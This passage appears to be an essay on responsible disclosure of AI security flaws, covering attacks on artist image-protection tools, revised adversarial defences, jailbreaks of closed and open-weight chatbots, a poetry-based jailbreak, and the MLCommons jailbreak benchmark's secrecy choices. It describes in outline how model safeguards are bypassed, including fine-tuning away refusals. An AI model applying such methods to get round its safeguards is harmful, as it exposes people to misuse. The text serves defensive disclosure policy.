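The next major attack, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), came from a different group. It detects and removes the alterations such tools make, and it worked on several of them, including Glaze and NightShade. NightShade, also from the Chicago group, tries to corrupt any model that trains on the pictures it has altered. In tests, LightShed identified 99.98 per cent of NightShade pictures and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones. The LightShed team put the combined downloads of Glaze and NightShade at over 8.8 million.

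Detection can sometimes help artists. A company that can pick out protected pictures may leave them out of its training data, which is what many of the artists want. The protection then works as a request not to train on the picture, but a forger who wants to copy one artist's style has no reason to honour it.

According to Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten*, the LightShed team said it had followed strict responsible disclosure protocols and described the work mainly as an effort to raise awareness. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists had to know they were still at risk, and that she hoped to work with others on better tools. The developers' answer was much the same as in 2024. Shan told MIT Technology Review that he still saw the tools as a deterrent, which could make it easier for AI companies to work with artists than to get around the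 tools, and that most artists understood the protection was temporary. This is a reasonable case for Glaze as a deterrent, though an artist who downloads it to protect their livelihood may expect more than that.

Getting around such protection has since become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary image-editing models, with no special adaptation, could remove the protection from pictures. They tested six protection schemes, including Mist, and in four comparisons their method did better than attacks that other researchers, including the LightShed team, had built for the purpose. More capable editing models removed protection more effectively. The researchers also tried to adapt two schemes to withstand their own attack, but both attempts failed.

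Companies improved their image models for ordinary commercial reasons, and the improvements happened to weaken protection that people had applied years earlier, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had predicted in 2021. The confirmation is useful because Carlini and his colleague Florian Tramèr, who worked on both the 2021 and 2024 papers, took no part in LightShed or the 2026 study. Pleimling and colleagues told the schemes' creators about their findings, but those creators could at best protect pictures that nobody has posted yet.

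### Defences that are broken and revised

Academic researchers go through a similar cycle with defences that few people use. Much of their work concerns adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that an image-recognition model gets them wrong. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against these that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven of them stopped standard attack programs from working out which changes would fool the model, but left the model easy to fool. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

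They published about three months before the conference met. Carlini writes that he told the authors about his attacks from this period and checked his results with them, but saw no benefit in waiting to publish because hardly anyone was using machine-learning models. Early publication also stopped other researchers from building on defences that did not work.

The dispute over Sabre, a defence that a major security conference accepted for 2024, took longer to settle. Carlini found an error in its authors' test code, and correcting one line reduced the model's accuracy under attack to zero. The authors then changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. Carlini found a second error, and changing one more line brought accuracy under attack below the baseline. After he published his critique online, the authors changed the defence again, and he reduced its accuracy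 to zero by disabling one line during the attack.

By then the defence was no longer the one the conference's reviewers had accepted. Readers of the original paper could not tell which version its claims applied to, and critics had to start again after each revision. Authors can keep revising indefinitely if a revision only has to stop the previous attack.

### When to withdraw a defence

Researchers lose little by withdrawing a defence's claims after a serious break if nobody relies on it. They can still revise the defence, but they should present the revision as a new one and let outsiders attack it first. The Sabre team could have done this after the first error, when no users would have lost protection. A small programming mistake in an otherwise sound defence might justify a quick correction instead, provided that someone outside the team confirms it.

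Withdrawing a defence is harder when people use it every day. Its developers have to ask whether an update would protect what those users care about. Fawkes users wanted to remain unrecognisable, and no update could achieve that once a company had their older photos. The case for withdrawing Fawkes was strong as soon as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had shown this, at least for users who already had photos online. A new user with no photos online might still gain some months of protection, but only by never posting an unprotected photo and trusting friends to do the same.

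Glaze is a closer case. Many artists have to show their work to find customers, so without Glaze they would often post it unprotected. A weak defence can be better for them than none, as long as they know it is weak. But Glaze also slightly degrades the pictures. If outside tests showed that new pictures treated with the latest version were as easy to imitate as unprotected ones, artists would be degrading their work for no benefit, and the team should stop offering Glaze.

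The developers are poorly placed to decide alone whether to withdraw the tool, because they have spent years on it and may feel responsible to the people who use it. They could commit in advance to withdrawing it if it fails a specific test, such as a comparison similar to Hönig and colleagues' but run by an independent group. They should also use the download page and update notices to tell users what has happened, since withdrawing the tool silently would leave people believing that their old pictures were safe.

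### Reporting flaws in open-weight models

An open-weight model has the same problem as a posted picture, except that the attacker holds the copy. Someone who wants a model to answer forbidden requests will not install a safer version. They may not even need a jailbreak, because they can train the downloaded model further until it stops refusing, or look for a copy that someone else has already changed. A new jailbreak for such a model therefore often adds little to what attackers can already do, and a long delay before publishing it protects few people.

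The finder should first check whether the attack also works on closed models, as Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack did. If it does, the companies that run those models can still block it for all their users, so the finder should tell them and base the waiting period mainly on how long they need to do so.

Several other organisations can also use a warning:

| Whom to tell | What they can still do |
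|---|---|
| The model's developer | Change the next version, and delay its release if necessary |
| Companies that run the model for customers | Add a safety classifier or switch to another version |
| Websites that distribute the model | Attach a warning or offer a corrected version by default |
| Makers of products built on the model | Limit what the model can do in their product |

Companies that run another developer's open-weight model on their own servers can screen requests and answers, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can, and their customers can't remove the screening. The model's developer may not know who all these companies are, so the finder should ask the developer to pass on the warning and should contact the largest companies directly.

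A waiting period is more useful when the flaw harms the people who run the model. For example, a prompt injection against an AI agent built on an open-weight model harms the business that runs the agent, so the business has a strong reason to install a corrected version, and a wait of some weeks gives it time to do so. When a model has memorised private information from its training data, there is usually no corrected version to install. Carlini says he publishes methods of extracting such data almost as soon as he finds them, because someone else might train and release another model on sensitive data while he waits. He made an exception for ChatGPT because OpenAI could change the API.

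If the developer is about to release another open-weight model, even a short wait can keep the flaw out of copies that nobody will be able to correct, so the finder should ask about release dates in the first message. Developers could also invite outsiders to attack a model before releasing its parameters, as Anthropic did with its classifiers before deploying them. Anthropic could still have repaired those classifiers afterwards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies that people have downloaded.

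## Deciding what to make public

When the waiting period ends, the finder has to decide what to publish, whether the developer has repaired the flaw, declined to repair it or never replied. The finder can publish some parts of a write-up and withhold others, because an attack write-up contains several kinds of information that are useful to different people.

### The parts of a finding

A jailbreak finding usually has five parts: the fact that the flaw exists, an explanation of how the attack works, the prompts that carry it out, any code that automates it, and the harmful answers it produced. Customers and regulators mostly need to know that the flaw exists. Developers of other models also need the explanation, and may need the prompts or code to test their own products. The harmful answers help specialists judge how severe the flaw is, but almost nobody else has a good use for them.

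For each part, the finder can ask who could do something new if it were published. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The zone differs from part to part. An explanation mostly helps skilled attackers, who can write their own code once they understand the idea, while finished code also helps people with very little skill.

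Suppose a team has found a universal jailbreak that gets two companies' chatbots to help with cyberattacks. The first company has blocked the attack and every variation the team tried. The second has acknowledged the report but has no fix yet. Suppose also that 1,000 people want to misuse the second chatbot. Ten of them could find the jailbreak themselves, 90 could rebuild it from a good explanation, and 900 could use it only if someone gave them finished prompts.

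| Part published | Defenders who gain | Attackers who gain the ability to use the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| That the flaw exists | The second company's customers, and regulators | 0 |
| How it works | Other developers, who can check their own models | 90 |
| Working prompts | Researchers who want to repeat the test | 990 |
| Code | Researchers who want to test many models | 990, who can also work faster |
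| Harmful answers | Specialists who grade severity | 0, but readers get the dangerous content without needing a chatbot |

Given these numbers, the team should announce now that the flaw exists and report how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. It should name the second company, because customers can't act on a warning that leaves out the product. Naming the company might draw attackers to its chatbot, but they would probably try every leading chatbot anyway. The team can send the explanation privately to other developers now and publish it when the second company has a fix or the deadline has passed. Few defenders need the prompts and code, so the team can give them to researchers who ask and can explain how they would use them. The harmful answers should go only to the two companies and to whoever grades the finding.

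In practice, publishing one part can lead people to work out the others. News that a jailbreak exists may encourage some of the 90 to look for it. Once the explanation is published, any one of them could write finished prompts and post them for the other 900. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper published without code often prompts further work that makes the research easier to use. Withholding the prompts therefore mainly gains time, which is useful if the second company uses it to finish the repair.

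If the second company said it could never fix the flaw, the team would have no repair to wait for. It would have to weigh how much the explanation would help 90 attackers against what other developers could learn from it, such as how to avoid the same weakness in their next models. Those developers could learn most of that from a private report, so the case for publishing the explanation would be weaker.

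### The case for openness

Publishing details lets other people check them. Carlini could find the errors behind Sabre's results, for example, because he had its authors' test code.

Attack papers need checking too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It found that the AI judges scoring the answers tended to count safe ones as unsafe. This error can make an attack look more effective than it is, and outsiders can hardly detect it unless they can read some of the answers or rerun the prompts.

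Publication also puts pressure on developers who have ignored a private report. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews posts by security researcher Johann Rehberger about flaws in AI products, including prompt injection. The vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in what Willison calls "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so after 90 or 120 days, and Rehberger then published. Staying silent longer would mostly have spared the vendors embarrassment, though Willison doesn't establish how many of them then fixed the flaws.

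Users had more reason to want a warning about these flaws than about most jailbreaks. Prompt injection harms the person running the AI agent, who, once warned, can limit what the agent may do without permission. Users usually carry out jailbreaks themselves, and the possible victims are other people, who may never have used the chatbot and can't protect themselves by switching it off. A public warning about a jailbreak is therefore useful mainly to governments and to businesses choosing a supplier.

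A warning can leave out the dangerous material. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) discusses LAION-5B, a large public dataset for training image models that turned out to contain child sexual abuse material. Its creators took it offline, and companies that had trained models on it had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. Those companies needed to know that the dataset contained the material, and they could be told without anyone republishing it.

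Other researchers may build defences if they can study the attack. Lent and colleagues favour releasing demonstration code where appropriate, because criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, whereas defenders are busy with alerts, repairs and their ordinary duties. They cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. But that figure also supports restraint, because many defenders will not have had time to act on the paper before such rapid attacks begin. The case for release is strongest for code that defenders can use immediately, such as a test for whether their own system is vulnerable.

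Finally, attackers may know of an attack before researchers publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. A group that already has working jailbreaks gains little from one more, but jailbreaks stop working as developers fix the flaws they exploit. Such a group therefore needs a steady supply, and researchers who publish finished prompts could provide it.

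### The case for restraint

A jailbreak prompt is often just text, so even if an expert took weeks to find it, someone with no skill may be able to copy it into a chatbot in seconds. The master-key attack that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss was harder to use, because it required someone to cut keys and try them in a lock.

A fix may also come too late, because blocking a published jailbreak stops it from working on new requests but doesn't delete the answers people have already saved. This hardly matters for a phishing email, which is useful only briefly, but instructions for making a weapon may stay useful for decades.

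Some knowledge can be misused in ways that no fix can prevent. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. Publishing the design of a centrifuge could have directly helped a country build a bomb, but it would not have helped a country that feared a nuclear attack build a better bunker. The same is true of the harmful answers in a jailbreak paper, such as instructions for making a weapon. The developer can learn how its safeguards failed without the public seeing those answers.

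Publication is also irreversible, whereas a finder who withholds something can still release it later. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every decision to publish as permanent and judged each item by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. For each kind of content, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, whether the content had a lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or physical resources. If attackers lacked only information, publishing it would remove their main obstacle.

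Deciding by the worst case is sensible for biological and chemical weapons, where many people could die. Applying the same rule to every security finding would justify publishing almost nothing, because nearly all of them have a bad worst case. Silence can also do permanent harm. As Carlini argued in the dispute over Glaze, an artist who posts pictures because nobody has said the tool is broken can't recall them later. A finder should therefore give the worst case more weight the graver it is, and ask whether anyone is relying on a false belief while the finding stays unpublished.

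### GPT-2 and the comparison with software

Researchers had a version of this argument in 2019, about whether to publish an AI model itself. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable English, but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. Today's chatbots are far more capable, so the case is useful mainly for the arguments it produced.

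A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, because it thought defenders should study what a malicious person might make. The team published the code but at first gave the larger model only to researchers who asked by email. It released that model to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that it carried dangers but argued that they were a reason to release it, because researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

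Socher had reversed his premise but still recommended publication. Shevlane and Dafoe traced his second argument, and much of the Grover team's, to computer security, where people say that attackers will get the knowledge anyway, that defenders need it, and that secrecy doesn't work. They asked when these claims are true.

What to make public depends partly on what attackers already know and can do, and on whether a cheap remedy exists. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether attackers share knowledge, whether defenders would have found the attack themselves, and how many more people would work on a solution after publication. These factors matter more when the possible harm is greater.

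Shevlane and Dafoe exclude one popular argument for publishing, which is that another team will soon publish the same thing. If ten teams have a dangerous result and each publishes because it expects the others to, all ten will publish, even though they might all have preferred that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. This is a good rule when the other teams are likely to follow it too. It is less convincing when one of them has already announced a publication date, because a team that stays silent then protects nobody and loses the chance to publish a safer version first.

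Shevlane and Dafoe gave three main reasons why publication may help defenders less in AI than in software. One is that AI can imitate people, so the weakness it exploits may be a social habit that no update can easily change. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

Their second reason concerns detection. The Grover team found that once a detector had filtered out the fake articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless it was trained on many new examples. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everybody's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. The third reason is that the defenders are often large technology companies, such as Facebook, whose many AI researchers may well discover the important facts themselves. Shevlane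 and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion isn't a complete guide to whether to publish.

Critics can reply that the most capable attackers, such as governments, don't need help from published research. The two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 did so partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider all potential attackers, including the many with less money and skill. They add that people who can rebuild a model from a paper may not have been able to devise it themselves. Their answer seems right, but it is a better reason to withhold the finished model than to withhold the paper.

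Their argument also applies only partly to jailbreaks. GPT-2 was a tool for deceiving people, whereas a jailbreak is an attack on a product that one company controls. That company can repair its product for all users at once, and Timm and colleagues' test results for Claude and GPT suggest that useful repairs exist. Large companies also do not find every weakness themselves, as OpenAI's incomplete filter for the training-data attack showed.

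For a jailbreak of a closed model, these facts favour publishing the explanation after the repair more strongly than Shevlane and Dafoe's general conclusion suggests. Their worries apply in full to attacks on open-weight models, because a repair doesn't reach existing copies, and to any harmful answer that describes something in the physical world.

### What researchers publish

Researchers who attack language models often don't discuss these questions in print. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, covering attacks, defences or both. They searched the field's main archive for terms such as "adversarial" and "backdoor", and chose 60 papers from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024.

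| What they looked for | Result among the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 papers |
| Some discussion of possible misuse | 37 per cent |
| A statement that the authors had told the developer first | None |
| No usable code | 36 per cent |

The researchers also disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they had designed, while another team warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it.

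The finding that no paper reported coordinated disclosure overstates the problem. Most of the papers attacked older models that anyone could download, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves and so had no outside developer to tell. Lent and colleagues could also count only what the papers said, so a team that wrote to OpenAI but didn't mention it would be counted as not having disclosed. The papers on newer commercial models didn't report disclosure either, which is more worrying. The sample also excludes papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Many attack papers first appear in that form, and Lent and colleagues fear that disclosure practice is worse among them.

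They recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. Authors who withhold their code should explain why and ask whether the paper is worth publishing without it. Reporting the contact takes one sentence and would let the next review measure what researchers actually do. The question about withheld code is useful, but the answer will often be yes. As the example of the two chatbots showed, readers can benefit from an explanation even if few of them need the code.

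The choice of what to publish was harder for the Italian team that got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by disguising harmful requests as poetry. The researchers withheld the poems that worked and printed a harmless one to illustrate the style. This kept finished prompts from people who would only have copied them. But the idea fits into a sentence and plenty of people can write verse, so withholding the prompts protected the public less than it would have with a more technical attack. The team could hardly have reported the finding without revealing the idea, and the idea alone could teach developers what they most needed to know. With a finding like this, telling developers early matters more than withholding details from the paper.

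### Attack papers that add little

Some papers teach defenders so little that even a small benefit to attackers is hard to justify. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) argues that academics have turned jailbreaking into a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for slightly higher scores. A typical paper takes a method that already works against certain models and raises its success rate by five percentage points. The essay recommends that researchers decide before they start whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit an old one.

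The essay compares attacks on AI systems to the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than fits there. After a famous article explained how to exploit the flaw, the influential later work found fundamentally new kinds of exploitation or built defences. Researchers did not write hundreds of papers on slight variations. In AI, researchers still use the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues to test how robust models are, and have largely ignored later marginal improvements on it.

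This argument is persuasive about what deserves a place at a conference, but weaker about what deserves testing. Timm and colleagues used known techniques and still found a large gap between developers, which is useful to know even if the flaw isn't new. Researchers who have made a small improvement to an attack can send it to the developer without writing a paper. If they want to show that an old problem persists, they can publish the success rates and leave out the improved method.

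Universities and conferences reward papers, however, and a private report brings an academic very little credit. Reviewers could reduce the number of marginal attacks published by asking what a developer would do differently after reading the paper. That would be a better test than novelty alone, because readers can learn about a new attack without learning how to prevent it.

### People who publish no paper

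Many people who find jailbreaks aren't academics. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many post their findings on X because they don't want to sign the NDAs attached to bug bounties. Some people who bypass official channels want attention, some want revenge on a vendor, and some hope to force a quick fix. Public posts get developers' attention, but they also give the prompt to everyone else at the same time.

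The best-known of these jailbreakers uses the name Pliny the Liberator. SecurityWeek identified him as the hacker behind the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026. In July he claimed to have a universal jailbreak but chose not to publish it. After Fable 5's withdrawal, anyone publishing a jailbreak that summer had to consider that it might help attackers and also cause ordinary customers to lose access to a product.

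Withholding the method was safer, but it left the public with a claim nobody could check. Such an announcement brings its author attention whether or not the jailbreak works. A jailbreaker could post a cryptographic hash of the prompt, as Verdult and colleagues did with their suppressed paper. The hash would show that the prompt existed by then, but a trusted tester would still have to run the prompt to see whether it worked. The developer needs the prompt itself to repair anything.

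Other people keep jailbreaks secret so that developers won't patch them. They may enjoy using an unrestricted model or want a reliable tool for their own tests. Secrecy keeps the method from most attackers, but it leaves the flaw open to anyone who finds it independently, and secrets tend to spread among friends. The number of published jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how many work, and people may still be finding jailbreaks even if a developer has received no reports lately.

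Hoarders who report a jailbreak will probably lose the use of it. A bounty can compensate them, and so can access to a less restricted model for legitimate testing. Public appeals to responsibility probably have less effect on people who stay silent mainly because they want to keep using the method.

### Open archives and closed benchmarks

Benchmark designers have to decide whether to publish whole collections of attacks. JailbreakBench, which other researchers released in 2024, makes its attacks public. According to Maple and colleagues, it uses a fixed set of harmful tasks and shared scoring settings, and researchers who submit an attack have to release their prompts. Anyone can therefore repeat a test and compare a new method with an old one under the same conditions.

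Much less of the MLCommons benchmark is public. Maple and colleagues started with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. They sent each request to the eight models as written, and again after disguising it with known jailbreak techniques. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, measures how much the jailbreaks weakened the safeguards.

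| Information | MLCommons benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall result | Public |
| Results by type of harm | Public, but only averaged over all eight models |
| Results by broad type of attack | Public, but only averaged over all eight models |
| Rules for scoring answers, and measured error rates | Public |
| The specific attacks, prompts and code | Authorised reviewers only |
| The AI judges' instructions and thresholds | Authorised reviewers only |
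| Each model's results by type of harm or attack | Withheld until the team can state margins of error |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the attacks secret. Publishing them could help people misuse the models, and it could ruin the test, because developers could train their models on the prompts and the models could then score better without being any safer. They keep the details of the AI judges secret partly for the same reason.

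The second reason, preserving the benchmark's future usefulness, is the stronger one here. MLCommons collected all the attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could already find many of them. The models are also open-weight, and people who download them can often remove the refusals. Publishing the collection with a success rate for each attack would still save attackers some searching.

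There is a sound statistical reason for withholding detailed results for each model, although doing so might look like a favour to developers because many of the benchmark's authors work for technology companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. With only 24 independent requests in a category, a measured failure rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Disguising the same 24 requests in several ways produces more answers but not more independent requests. The AI judges also make mistakes, which Maple and colleagues can't yet include in the margin. A table ranking the models by how readily they help with weapons would have looked far more precise than it was, and attackers could have used it to choose a model.

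The team considered the most sensitive categories separately. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects never to publish more than the average over all the models. For child sexual exploitation, MLCommons expects to publish results for individual models once they are accurate enough, because child-safety experts advised that these would be valuable to organisations that respond to it. The two categories are equally grave, but those organisations can act on knowing which model fails at child protection, and that is a better basis for deciding than how alarming a topic sounds.

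### Partial publication

Publishing aggregate results, such as the average over eight models or the number of jailbreaks a company fixed in a year, can warn the public and put some pressure on an industry while giving attackers very little. But an average hides the company that is doing badly, and outsiders have to trust whoever calculated it. Aggregates are more credible when an independent reviewer has seen the evidence behind them.

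Access for vetted researchers is meant to provide that check. MLCommons reserves its prompts, answers and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far this has included a review of the attacks by one of its member organisations. Such a review can catch mistakes, but it won't satisfy someone who distrusts MLCommons members in general. A review by an outside auditor who could publish a critical verdict without revealing any prompts would be more convincing.

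Every additional reviewer could leak the material, as a recipient of CERT/CC's reports apparently did in 2003. If the vetting committee accepts only people from well-known institutions, it will exclude many of the independent researchers who find jailbreaks. Clear criteria would help, such as a specific research question, secure storage and a named person responsible for the material. The organisation should also publish how many applications it refuses and tell those applicants why.

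Delayed release suits information that becomes less dangerous over time. A prompt that exploits a closed model loses most of its value to attackers once the developer has blocked it and its close variants, and researchers can then study it openly. Delay helps much less with an open-weight model, and not at all with instructions that would still work in a laboratory ten years from now. The finder should tie the release to an event, such as a successful test of the fix, and set a final date so that a slow developer can't postpone publication forever. Publishing a prompt also raises its severity on scales that count discoverability, so the finder should tell the developer the date in advance.

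Benchmark designers can combine these approaches. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test on which the jailbreak benchmark builds, divides more than 24,000 prompts per language into a public practice set and a private official set. Anyone can use the public prompts to judge whether the test is reasonable. If a model does much better on the public set than on an equally difficult private one, its developer may have trained it on the published prompts. The jailbreak benchmark could do the same by publishing a few old attacks that no longer work on current models and adding more to the public set with each new version.
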